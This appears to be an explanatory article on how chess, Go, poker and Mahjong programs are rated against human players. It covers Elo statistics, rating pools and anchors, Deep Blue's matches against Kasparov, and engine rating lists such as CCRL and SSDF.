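# How chess, Go, poker and Mahjong programs have been rated against human players

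## What does a rating measure, and how is a program put on a human scale?

Computer programs have reached the level of the best human players in chess, Go, poker and Mahjong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus beat four poker professionals in 2017, and Microsoft's Suphx reached one of the top grades on a Japanese Mahjong server in 2019. In chess and Go, the usual measure of playing strength is a rating, a number computed from results and used to predict how a player will score against others in the same system.

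A rating describes a player's results within a rating pool, a group of players who have played one another directly or are linked through common opponents. If a thousand programs play only each other, their ratings may rank them well and predict their games accurately without showing whether the best of them could beat even a weak human player. A program's rating shows its strength relative to people only if some set of games or moves links the program to them.

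Linking a program's rating to a human scale is harder in some games than in others. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and there are no dice or cards, so even a few dozen games give real evidence of who is stronger. In poker, players hold hidden cards dealt at random, and a weak player can come out ahead over a long evening, so researchers measure money won per hand over many thousands of hands. Mahjong has hidden tiles, a random draw and four players, and its online servers grade people by where they tend to finish. Most rating theory comes from chess, but a link to human players is necessary in all four games.

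### The expected-score formula

Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, began work on his system in 1959. FIDE, the World Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. It makes one commitment: the difference between two players' ratings fixes the share of points each should expect, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. In the form now most common, a player with rating $R$ facing an opponent with rating $R_i$ has the expected score

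$$E_i(R) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings are each expected to score 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent is expected to score 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher is expected to score 0.91. These numbers are shares of the points, not chances of winning. A draw counts as half a point, so 76 points from 100 games could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

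After each event, a federation changes a player's rating by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score and $K$ is a constant that sets how fast ratings respond to results. Under the FIDE (2023) regulations, effective from March 2024, $K$ is 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. A human rating is therefore a running average over a long history of results. A program that plays only one match has no such history, but it can earn a performance rating, which is the rating at which its expected score over those games would equal its actual score.

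### Seven points from ten games

To find a performance rating, treat the opponents' ratings as fixed and look for the $R$ that solves

$$\sum_i \bigl(S_i - E_i(R)\bigr) = 0$$

This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the rating under which the observed results were most probable. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, used exactly this method to rate language models against a chess engine, a specialised program that chooses moves. They took the standard error from the same quantities:

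$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i E_i(1 - E_i)\,(\ln 10/400)^2}}$$

A 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

Suppose a program scores 7 points from 10 games against opponents all rated 2500. The rating that makes 0.7 the expected score is 2500 + 400 log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 2647. (FIDE's conversion table, which follows a slightly different curve, gives 2649.) With only ten games, the standard error is about 120 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2412 to 2882. The lower end is just above the 2400 that FIDE requires for the title of International Master, and the upper end is Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any human has held.

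More games help, but slowly, since the error falls with the square root of their number. With the score held at 70%:

| Games | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | ±235 |
| 30 | 69 | ±136 |
| 100 | 38 | ±74 |
| 400 | 19 | ±37 |
| 1,000 | 12 | ±23 |

These figures ignore draws, which make a score vary less. If the seven points came from four wins and six draws, the interval would shrink to about 125 points on either side. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, used a different model of how performances vary and put the standard deviation for ten games at 89 points. He wanted at least thirty games before placing reasonable confidence in a rating.

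The formula treats the opponents' ratings as exact, so any error in them carries over to the result without widening the interval. It also gives no finite rating for a perfect score, because a higher rating always fits that score better. FIDE uses a notional 800-point difference in such cases. Winning every game of a short match still gives a lower bound on a program's margin over its human opponents, but no upper bound. After ten straight wins, the lower bound is about 183 points, because a player with that advantage would win all ten games only one time in twenty, ignoring draws.

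### Why a pool needs an anchor

The formula uses only the difference $R_i - R$. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool therefore leaves every expected score unchanged, so results within the pool cannot show which set of numbers is right. Elo called the number assigned to any level of skill "entirely arbitrary".

In one of his examples, Elo rated nine nineteenth-century masters from the games they had played against one another. He started each man at 500 and recalculated until the ratings stopped changing. Paul Morphy came out at 695 and Adolf Anderssen at 552. To place them on the FIDE scale of his day, Elo advised adding 2,000 to each rating, which puts Morphy at 2695 and Anderssen at 2552. The gap is still 143 points, so Morphy is still expected to take about 70% of the points against Anderssen. The games among the nine determined only the differences between their ratings, so the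 2,000 had to come from elsewhere.

An anchor supplies that extra piece of information. It is a player or program whose rating is held fixed so that others can be rated relative to it. The choice of anchor can matter far more than the error bars suggest. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to choose chess moves without searching ahead. They then ran a tournament among their networks and several engines, with 400 games for each pair. The chess server Lichess had given the largest network two ratings, 2299 from games against other programs and 2895 from games against people. The team anchored its tournament to the first, which put the engine Stockfish 16, at one of its settings, at 2935 with a stated error of 23 points. Anchoring the same games to the second rating would have put Stockfish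 at 3531.

Rating scales also shift over time. Elo described how young players enter a pool with low ratings, improve, and take points from opponents who have not become weaker, so ratings fall across the pool. Federations counter this by adding points. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a one-time increase for every player rated between 1000 and 2000, and a new floor of 1400. The change raised some 350,000 players' ratings by up to 400 points, according to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*, although their playing strength had not changed. A comparison with "a 1500 player" therefore needs to specify both the federation and the date.

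### FIDE, Chess.com and Lichess

The three best-known chess scales, those of FIDE, Chess.com and Lichess, all use four-digit numbers, but Lichess' help page *Chess rating systems* explains why their ratings aren't equivalent. FIDE uses Elo's system. Chess.com uses Glicko-1, a descendant of Elo's system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and Lichess uses Glicko-2, which adds a measure of how erratic the player's results are. Lichess starts everyone at 1500, Chess.com lets new members choose their starting rating, and FIDE calculates a first rating from a newcomer's results plus two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Lichess also keeps a separate rating for each speed of play, as *UniMaia* (2026) notes, so one person can have half a dozen Lichess ratings.

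Chess ratings from different sites are not directly comparable. Kolasani and colleagues give the average Chess.com rating as 611, over 63 million players, while *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) gives the Lichess average as 1525. Much of the gap comes from where each site starts its members, so it does not mean that the typical Lichess user is far stronger. Subtracting 900 points would not make the ratings equivalent, because the sites attract different mixes of beginners and club players and may assign different rating gaps to the same difference in skill. Players with accounts on both sites allow a rough conversion, but it holds best for people like them at the speeds they play. It is less reliable for programs, which are not much like these players.

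### Is one number per player enough?

Strictly, a single number does not capture all that matters about a player's strength, although everything so far assumes it does. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested this assumption on eight large collections of results, including chess games by 185,000 players and Go games by 426,000. For most of these collections, they fitted ratings to one part of the games, then checked whether adding those older ratings as extra variables improved the fit to the rest. Under Elo's model, the older ratings should not improve the fit once each player has a best-fitting rating. They did improve it, and the model failed the test on all eight collections.

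Rating systems that give each player a single number forecast results well. Tang and colleagues scored each system by a loss that is lower for better predictions and stands at 0.693 for someone who always guesses fifty-fifty. On chess, plain Elo reached 0.639, and a system with four-dimensional ratings did no better to three decimal places. TrueSkill, which gives each player one skill number with an uncertainty attached, reached 0.631, and it was also the best on Go. Tang and colleagues suggest that most players have too few games for a more complex rating to be estimated well. The complex systems predicted better when games were plentiful, as with the 27 competitors in the card game Hearthstone who had thousands each. Programs can play thousands of games in a day, so a single number is less likely to be the best summary of their skill. A single number also cannot represent a cycle, in which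 A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A rating gap of a given size may not mean the same thing among programs as among people. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, compared the Elo formula's predictions with the results of about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. Playing White, and so moving first, was worth about 35 points among humans and 39 among engines. Apart from this edge, human underdogs did better than the formula predicts, and engine underdogs did worse. In Berg's fitted model, a 2400 player with White against Carlsen at 2872 scores like a 2573 player. An engine rated 3400 with White against one rated 3200 scores as if it were rated 119 points higher, and the first move explains only about a third of that difference. A 200-point gap therefore produces more lopsided results between engines than between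 people, so matching an engine scale to a human scale at one point does not align the rest.

### Four ways to link a program to people

The most direct method is a match against human players with established ratings. The games can be played under serious conditions against known opponents, and the program's performance rating can be calculated from the results. But few such games have been played. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* counts only a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under standard tournament conditions in forty years, with a dozen at most for any major version of one program. An even score over twelve games leaves an interval of nearly 200 rating points either side of the estimate. By the time a team could arrange more games, it usually had a new version of the program, and the old results were for a version that no longer competed.

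Open play on a server solves the shortage of human opponents, because hundreds of people will play a program within days. If the account is anonymous, they have no reason to adopt special tactics against a machine. The resulting rating applies to that server's pool and that speed of play. Ruoss and colleagues described their network as grandmaster level because it was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess. Against programs, the same network was rated 2299, which is 596 points lower. A player with a 596-point advantage over an opponent would be expected to score 97%. They suggested three reasons for the gap. Humans resign lost positions, whereas programs play on and sometimes escape, because the network could dither when it was winning. Few people on Lichess play programs, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart. Programs may also punish the network's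 occasional tactical slips more severely. The team did not determine which reason mattered most, but the gap shows that a Lichess rating is incomplete without information about the opponents. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a blitz rating of 1493, give or take 61, for a chess-playing network after 55 games, of which 13%, or about seven, were against humans.

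When human opponents are too weak, too slow or too expensive, researchers have the new program play an older one whose rating comes from games with people. Kolasani and colleagues rated language models this way against the engine Dragon 1, whose makers estimate its lowest skill level at 250 on the Chess.com scale and each further level at 125 points more. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, was rated about 758, including 35 points added because it always played Black. It scored 71.9% against level 5 and 3.0% against level 10. Converted separately, with the same 35 points added, those scores give ratings of about 948 and 806. Both exceed the pooled 758, so its results against some of the weaker levels must have implied ratings below 758. Either the engine's levels are unevenly spaced or a single rating does not describe this model well, and the interval around 758 accounts for neither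 possibility.

Stockfish's adjustable levels are a common substitute for Dragon's, with the same weakness. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) warns that their published ratings shift with the hardware, the version and the time allowed, and treats them only as approximate reference points. The link to human ratings is weakest at the top of the scale. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess engine of that name, found too few games between engines and players with FIDE ratings to relate the two pools accurately. Self-play, in which a program plays itself or its earlier versions, can extend a rating scale but can't connect it to human ratings. Ken Thompson played his chess machine Belle against itself at different search depths and found a gain of about 200 points for each extra half-move it looked ahead. The experiment didn't test whether Belle would gain as much against people, and a follow-up found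 that the gains shrank at greater depths.

The remaining method grades individual moves instead of game results. In the late 1970s Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec gave 24 test positions to programs and to human players of known rating. The humans solved between 2 and 21 of them, and their scores rose with rating, so a program's score could be converted into a rating too. Belle's was 2150. Regan's later approach uses real games instead of test positions. A strong engine analyses every move, and a statistical model converts the size and frequency of the errors into a rating. The model was fitted to thousands of games by humans rated between 1600 and 2700. It rated Belle's play at the 1983 US Open at 2180, close to the older figure, though the sample was 279 moves and the error bars were 300 points. The advantage of grading moves is that each game provides dozens of them but only one result. Regan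 concedes that the rating measures how closely a player's choices resemble those of the judging engine, and that setting an opponent difficult problems earns little credit.

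## How strong was Deep Blue?

Deep Blue never earned a federation rating. Its two full-size versions played twelve serious games, all against Garry Kasparov in two short matches, so any estimate of its strength rests mainly on those games. Its predecessors have a longer record because their makers entered them in ordinary tournaments.

### Levy's bet and the Fredkin prizes

For a decade, the best-known test of a chess program was whether it could beat David Levy, a Scottish player. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how this began at a conference party in Edinburgh in August 1968. Levy, then the Scottish champion, had just won a friendly game against John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of the bet.

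Levy went on to become an International Master with a FIDE rating of 2380, and Regan points out that a program would need to reach that level to meet him on equal terms. By early 1977 the best candidate was CHESS 4.5, from Northwestern University. Carnegie-Mellon University's press release *Chess match* (1977) gave the program's rating as 2070 after 16 tournament games and Levy's as 2375. A gap of 305 points gives the weaker side an expected score of about 15%. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon and a former world correspondence champion, thought the program had one chance in ten of winning.

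Levy won the bet in August 1978 by beating an improved version, CHESS 4.7. The score was 3½–1½, according to The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. Those five games give the program a performance rating of about 2233, with a 95% interval of about 330 points either side (ignoring draws). Levy's own rating lies well inside that interval, so the match was weak evidence about who was the better player. He also beat the program Cray Blitz in 1984, but lost 0–4 to the machine Deep Thought in 1989, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

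The Fredkin Foundation offered prizes for chess machines that reached set levels. Ken Thompson and Joseph Condon of Bell Laboratories won $5,000 for Belle, the first machine with a master's rating. Belle passed 2200 in 1983, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). The foundation offered another $10,000 for the first computer to perform above 2500, roughly grandmaster level, over 25 consecutive games. The final prize was for beating the world champion in a regulation match, with no rating required.

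Deep Thought's makers claimed the $10,000 in December 1988. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed its chip, announced in the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter, that it had performed at about 2660. A rating based on 25 games has a margin of roughly 140 points either way, so even the low end, about 2520, was slightly above the required rating. The figure is somewhat flattering, though, because Deep Thought had played 42 rated games by then, and a good result in any of the 18 runs of 25 consecutive games would have been enough. Hsu also noted that the US Chess Federation ratings he was using ran 70 to 100 points higher than FIDE's.

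### Deep Thought among the grandmasters

Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon built Deep Thought around special-purpose chips that searched about 700,000 positions a second. In May 1988 it tied for second in a field of more than twenty masters. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) reports that it scored 8½ out of 12 at the US Open that August despite hardware and software bugs.

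Its best result came that November in Long Beach, California, where it scored 6½ out of 8 and tied for first with the grandmaster Tony Miles. It also beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title who had a FIDE rating of 2560. Hsu gave its performance rating there as 2745 on the US scale, but with only eight games, that figure has a margin of error of about 300 points. Two months earlier another Carnegie Mellon machine, Hitech, had beaten the grandmaster Arnold Denker 3½–½, but Denker was past his peak and rated only 2410. Because grandmasters keep the title for life, some wins against them are more impressive than others.

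Hsu and colleagues report that by the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86% in fourteen against International Masters. They placed its US rating of 2552, which also reflected dozens of games against weaker players, in the bottom half of the grandmaster range. Kasparov had beaten an experimental six-processor version 2–0 in October 1989.

Forecasts of the next machine's strength differed. Hsu and colleagues extrapolated from past gains through faster search and expected it to examine a billion positions a second and play at 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's best rating. Kasparov conceded that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" Berliner and three co-authors, whom Regan quotes, concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach championship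 level in the foreseeable future. Murray Campbell, who later joined the Deep Blue team, co-authored both Hsu's and Berliner's forecasts.

Deep Thought 2, a prototype with up to 24 processors, had mixed results against human players in 1993. It beat the Danish national team 3–1 but scored only 1½ out of 4 against Larsen.

### Twenty-two games

By this time, Hsu, Campbell and others had moved to IBM, where the project was renamed Deep Blue. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports 22 games played under tournament conditions. Deep Blue Jr., a single computer with a small share of the chess chips, played ten of them. The team used it to practice against American grandmasters.

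| When | Version | Hardware | Opponent | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1996 match | Deep Blue Jr. | 1 node, 24 chips | Ilya Gurevich | 1½–½ |
| Before the 1996 match | Deep Blue Jr. | 1 node, 24 chips | Patrick Wolff | 1–1 |
| Before the 1996 match | Deep Blue Jr. | 1 node, 24 chips | Joel Benjamin | 0–2 |
| February 1996 | Deep Blue I | 36 nodes, 216 chips | Garry Kasparov | 2–4 |
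| Before the 1997 match | Deep Blue Jr. | 1 node, 24 newer chips | Larry Christiansen | 1½–½ |
| Before the 1997 match | Deep Blue Jr. | 1 node, 24 newer chips | Michael Rohde | 1½–½ |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue II | 30 nodes, 480 newer chips | Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ |

In Philadelphia in 1996, Deep Blue I won the opening game against Kasparov, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. The match stood at 2–2 after four games, and Kasparov won the last two. In New York the following year, he won game 1, lost game 2, drew the next three and lost game 6 in 19 moves.

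The machines in the two matches differed too much for the results to be pooled. For the rematch the team designed a new chip, which recognised over 8,000 features of a position instead of about 6,400, and more than doubled the number of chips. Deep Blue I had searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, while its successor averaged 126 million on its longer searches during the match. Campbell and colleagues thought the search was already good enough, and spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function, which gives each position a score. They had also hired Benjamin as a consultant, largely because he had beaten Deep Blue Jr. 2–0.

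The match scores alone don't prove that the 1997 machine was stronger than the 1996 one. The 1996 result puts Deep Blue I about 120 points below Kasparov, and the 1997 result puts Deep Blue II about 58 above him, an apparent gain of 178 points with a margin of error of about 305 either way. The hardware, the new evaluation function and the judgement of people who watched both matches are better evidence of progress. Soon after the rematch, Schaeffer and Plaat found in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the new machine made fewer and less serious errors.

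Deep Blue Jr.'s games add little evidence about Deep Blue's strength. Deep Blue Jr. scored 3 out of 4 in 1997, which corresponds to a rating about 190 points above the average of its two opponents, with a margin of error of more than 200 rating points. The full machine had twenty times as many chips and searched several times as many positions, so it was presumably stronger, but nobody measured how much stronger.

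### What 3½–2½ implies

Deep Blue scored 3.5 points out of 6, or 58.3%, which corresponds to a rating difference of

$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{3.5}{2.5} \approx 58$$

Kasparov's rating had just reached a new high, which Schaeffer and Plaat put at 2820. Based on that figure, Deep Blue's performance rating was about 2878.

Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one, and the draws narrow the margin of error. With $S_i$ for the score in each game, $\bar S$ for the average and $n$ for the number of games, the standard error is

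$$SE = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}{\bar S(1-\bar S)\,(\ln 10/400)} = \frac{0.140}{0.00140} \approx 100$$

The numerator is the uncertainty in the average score, and the denominator is how much the expected score rises per rating point. The 95% interval therefore extends about 197 points either side of the estimate, from 138 points below Kasparov to 255 above, or from about 2680 to 3075. Ignoring the draws would widen the margin to about 282 points. The 197-point margin is a little too small, because the spread of results is itself estimated from six games.

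Deep Blue won the match, but six games were too few to show that it was the stronger player. If the two had been equally strong and had drawn half their games on average, each would have had a 39% chance of winning a six-game match, with a tie otherwise. Even if Kasparov had been 50 rating points stronger, Deep Blue would still have won about one match in five. With the same percentage score and share of draws, it would have taken about 68 games for the lower end of the interval for the rating difference to rise above zero.

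The six games were still informative about larger differences in strength. Under the same model, a machine rated 2500 would score 3½ or more against a 2820 opponent less than once in a thousand matches, so Deep Blue was almost certainly better than an ordinary grandmaster. It was also not the 3400 player forecast in 1990, since a machine rated even 500 points above Kasparov would average about 5.7 points out of 6. However, that forecast depended on searching a billion positions a second, and Deep Blue fell well short of that speed.

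IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history, calls the result "a resounding victory". Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists who worked on game programs, wrote at the time that the machine was "not yet" better than the best humans. They thought Kasparov had played better chess but failed to convert his chances. Regan's grading of the moves suggests that Deep Blue played better, at 2850 to Kasparov's 2585, though the margins of error overlap.

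### Preparation against one man

The calculation makes two questionable assumptions: that Kasparov played to his rating and that Deep Blue was equally strong in all six games.

IBM's team had prepared Deep Blue for one opponent, Kasparov. They added some evaluation features to address problems that had shown up in the 1996 games. Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions, focusing on openings they expected Kasparov to play. A machine tuned this way might do less well against other players, and Schaeffer and Plaat suggested that the positional style of Anatoly Karpov, the previous champion, could give it trouble. Campbell and colleagues reply that none of the opening preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov came up in the match. This answers only part of the objection, because the team had also changed the evaluation function.

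Human challengers also prepare for the champion, but the champion can study their games too. The Spectator reported that before the 1989 match Kasparov had gone through Deep Thought's earlier games and found it vulnerable to slow strategic pressure. In 1997 he had no tournament games by the new full-size machine to study. He fell back on the standard advice for playing against computers, which was to avoid early confrontation and wait for positional mistakes. This worked in game 1 but not afterwards. He also chose openings that he seldom played. His 2820 rating came from games against people, mostly in his own style, and he may well have been weaker than that when playing in a different one. If so, 2878 is too high an estimate of how Deep Blue would have done against grandmasters in general.

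Game 6, which decided the match, tested Kasparov's choice of opening far more than Deep Blue's search. His seventh move was a known mistake in the Caro-Kann Defence that allowed a strong knight sacrifice. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later gave a different explanation, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He said he knew about the sacrifice but expected a computer to decline it, because it brought no concrete gain that a machine could calculate. He concluded that the move was already in Deep Blue's opening book.

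### Changes between games

Another complaint was that the team could adjust Deep Blue during the match, so Kasparov never faced quite the same opponent twice. Before each game the team picked openings to suit the state of the match, and they kept a small "override" book for last-minute corrections.

Kasparov also adjusted between games. After losing the first game in 1996, he studied the machine's play, found weaknesses and won three of the remaining five. In New York he had his own team, including the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian. The staff's changes to Deep Blue between games therefore don't make the result unfair, but they mean that the rating describes the machine and its staff together. Deep Blue might have done worse if it had been left unchanged for all six games.

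### The resignation in game 2

In game 2, Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov in the kind of closed, manoeuvring position that was supposed to suit a human, and Kasparov resigned after its 45th move. Internet analysts soon found he could probably have forced a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the other side cannot escape. He later said he had never before resigned a drawn position.

A draw in that game would have made the match score 3–3 and reduced the estimate of Deep Blue's advantage from 58 points to zero. Deep Blue also missed a chance. Analysis after game 1 showed that it could have drawn that game, and the extra half point would have raised its estimated advantage to 120 points. Kasparov missed at least one win in game 4. Ratings are based on actual results, whether or not the players deserved them. Missed chances tend to even out over hundreds of games, but in a six-game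 match a single half point can move the estimate by about 60 points.

The game may also have affected the ones that followed. Kasparov wrote that it left a scar and kept him from concentrating as he usually did. The standard error is calculated as if the six games were independent, so if one loss made others more likely, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Because only Kasparov could be demoralised, the match measured some mixture of chess skill and nerves.

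### Secrecy and the missing rematch

Kasparov was most suspicious of move 37 of the same game, when Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and made a quiet bishop move instead. He could not see how a machine that found this move could then overlook a perpetual check, and he suggested that a human might have intervened. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three because its first choice looked worse as the search went deeper, and the perpetual check lay a few moves beyond what it could search. They considered the accusation unsubstantiated.

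Kasparov's complaint about access was better founded. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, an essay for Time magazine, he wrote that IBM had controlled the site and the playing conditions, and that he still had not received the full printouts of the machine's calculations. Schaeffer and Plaat agreed that it was awkward for one company to be both opponent and sponsor, since it was paying the officials, but added that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Kasparov accepted blame for the terms, saying, "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions." The secrecy left outsiders with less to check and Kasparov with less to prepare from, but it is not evidence of cheating.

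Kasparov proposed a new match of ten games over twenty days, with an independent organiser and advance access to the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent. The designers would not commit to a rematch. "There are a lot of great chess players," said Joe Hoane of the team, according to Deseret News' *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch*. Keene (1997) reported in *Blue funk* that by October IBM had turned down the challenge and retired the machine.

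IBM had refused a rematch when Kasparov was willing to play. After leaving IBM, Hsu tried once more to arrange one. He bought the rights to the chess chip, and in late 1999 he asked Kasparov's agent whether the challenge still stood. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a newspaper chess column, cites Hsu's open letter as saying that, after a long exchange, the agent replied that Kasparov did not want "to be involved in any way".

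If the machine had stayed the same and the results had kept the same pattern, the ten extra games would have brought the total to sixteen and cut the margin of error from 197 points to about 120, still twice Deep Blue's apparent lead.

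## What does a chess engine's rating above 3,600 mean?

Within a decade of Deep Blue's retirement, the strongest chess players were engines that anyone could run on a PC, and grandmasters had largely stopped playing serious matches against them on equal terms. The engines kept playing one another, and volunteers used the results to rate them. Stockfish, a free engine that has led most of the rating lists for years, is rated about 3,600 in the slower games, some 700 points above Carlsen's peak. That rating summarizes games between engines well, but using it to predict results against people means extrapolating a long way from a few dozen games against humans, most of them twenty years old.

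### How the lists are made

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has the oldest of the well-known lists. Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* dates it to 1984. SSDF's testers used full tournament time limits, 40 moves in two hours, and ran the two programs on separate, connected PCs. Volunteers can play fewer games at this pace, but *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) still drew on 162,991 games by 435 computers, each a program running on particular hardware.

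CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists), a volunteer group founded in 2005, tests more engines at faster speeds. On its main list, 40/15, each side gets the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel processor from 2013. Testers have different computers, so each runs a benchmark and adjusts the time limit. Under an earlier version of the rules, a computer that took 55 seconds to finish the benchmark, compared with 48 on the reference machine, got 46 minutes instead of 40. The rules also require testers to turn off engines' own opening books and any learning between games. Games start from general-purpose openings of up to 12 moves. A pair of engines usually plays 30 games, and testers avoid pairing engines rated more than about 400 points apart.

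In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), engines play one game at a time on powerful shared hardware with long time limits. The best two meet in a 100-game final, playing each opening twice with colours reversed. Hardware is harder to equalise there because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and its main rival, Leela Chess Zero, runs on graphics chips. Ed Schröder, the programmer of the engine Rebel, suggests in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026) that for most TCEC finals it is unclear which engine had the better hardware.

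CCRL alone offers several answers to the question of how strong the best engine is:

| CCRL list | Date | Engine | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/15 | January 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | about 3,600 |
| Blitz | May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1, 8 processors | 3,792 |
| Chess324 (some pieces shuffled) | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3,829 |
| Chess960 (back rank shuffled) | September 2026 | Reckless 0.9.0 | 4,101 |

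The first figure comes from De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, the blitz figure from CCRL (2026), and the others from Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. CCRL was just starting to test Stockfish 19 that month. De Billoëz, an engine author, concluded from the 200-point gap between Stockfish's blitz and slower ratings that at least one must be wrong. John Kominek, who measures engines as a hobby, replied that the ratings come from two pools with no games between them, so they don't have to agree.

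### How the lists were tied to human ratings

In the 1980s buyers of chess computers wanted to know how a machine would do at their club, so SSDF tried to keep its ratings in line with human ratings by correcting them repeatedly. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records six reductions between 1985 and 1989, ranging from 3 to about 70 points, which together lowered every rating by about 180 points. In August 2000 SSDF subtracted another 100 points because the ratings at the top of its list were too high compared with those of humans.

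All seven corrections lowered the ratings, probably because a rating gap between two engines tends to overstate the difference in their results against people. A list that matched human ratings one year would then have become too high as engines improved. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gaps, so the error comes back. Kominek adds that the human games behind the SSDF link were never as good as one would have liked.

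CCRL also once took 100 points off its lists, with less evidence for the change. The CCRL member Adam Hair recalls in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction* that somebody suggested the ratings were too high and a majority of members agreed. He said the aim was not statistical accuracy. A rival list, CEGT, cut its ratings by 200 points at about the same time, so the difference between the two lists grew from roughly 50 points to 150.

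The best check on the level comes from the last serious matches between grandmasters and PC engines. Two contributors to Kaufman's *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, a forum discussion from 2020, put some of those results beside the ratings that the same or similar versions held on the two lists:

| Year | Engine | Opposition | Engine's score | CCRL | CEGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
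| 2001 | Rebel Century | Loek van Wely | 2 of 4 | 2543 | 2379 |
| 2004 | Fritz 8 | three grandmasters | 3½ of 4 | 2700 | 2506 |
| 2005 | Fritz 9 | three grandmasters | 2 of 4 | 2742 | 2576 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz 10 | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 of 6 | 2830 | 2659 |

Van Wely's FIDE rating was 2714, so Rebel's even score against him put it 171 points above its CCRL rating, though the margin of error over four games is about 340 points either way. Deep Fritz won two games and drew four against Kramnik, then world champion and rated 2750. That gives a performance rating of about 2870, with a margin of roughly 147 points. CCRL's rating of 2830 is well within that range, and CEGT's 2659 is below it.

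Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, thinks CCRL's numbers in this range are too low if anything. He points out in Picado's *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019) that Kramnik could see the engine's opening book during the games and had months to practise against a copy of the program. At around 2,800, CCRL's scale is therefore probably within 100 or 200 points of FIDE's. Kaufman also found that CCRL and CEGT agreed at about 3,500, which is too high to check against people, but differed by 200 to 250 points among engines of strong amateur strength.

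### From 2,800 to 3,600

CCRL's testers avoid mismatches, so no engine near 3,600 plays Deep Fritz 10 for its rating. Intermediate engines, each beating the one below, link the top of the list to the engines that people once played. The calculation assumes that rating gaps add up, so if A is 400 points above B and B is 400 above C, A should score 99% against C. It also assumes that a gain of 800 points against engines is worth 800 against people. The SSDF corrections cast doubt on the second assumption, as did Berg's finding that equal rating gaps produce more lopsided results between engines than between humans.

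Engine testers have tried to estimate how CCRL ratings convert to FIDE ratings. In Pittlik's 2016 discussion *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Kai Laskos used a rule of thumb in which the two scales agree at 2,800 and each further CCRL point is worth 0.7 of a FIDE point. Kaufman preferred about 0.85 for CCRL's slower list. Under these rules, a CCRL rating of 3,600 becomes 3,360 or 3,480. A human rated 2,800 would then be expected to score 3.8 or 2.0 points in 100 games against the engine, compared with 1.0 if its CCRL rating were treated as a FIDE rating. Nobody has played the hundred or more serious games needed to distinguish between these forecasts, and CCRL has changed its calculations since Laskos and Kaufman proposed their figures.

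Fast games against a human provide a little direct evidence. According to Kaufman, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, scored one point in about 20 games against Komodo running on a single processor thread with a limited opening book. Kaufman estimated from this result that Komodo's FIDE blitz rating would be about 3,400, with a margin of error of several hundred points.

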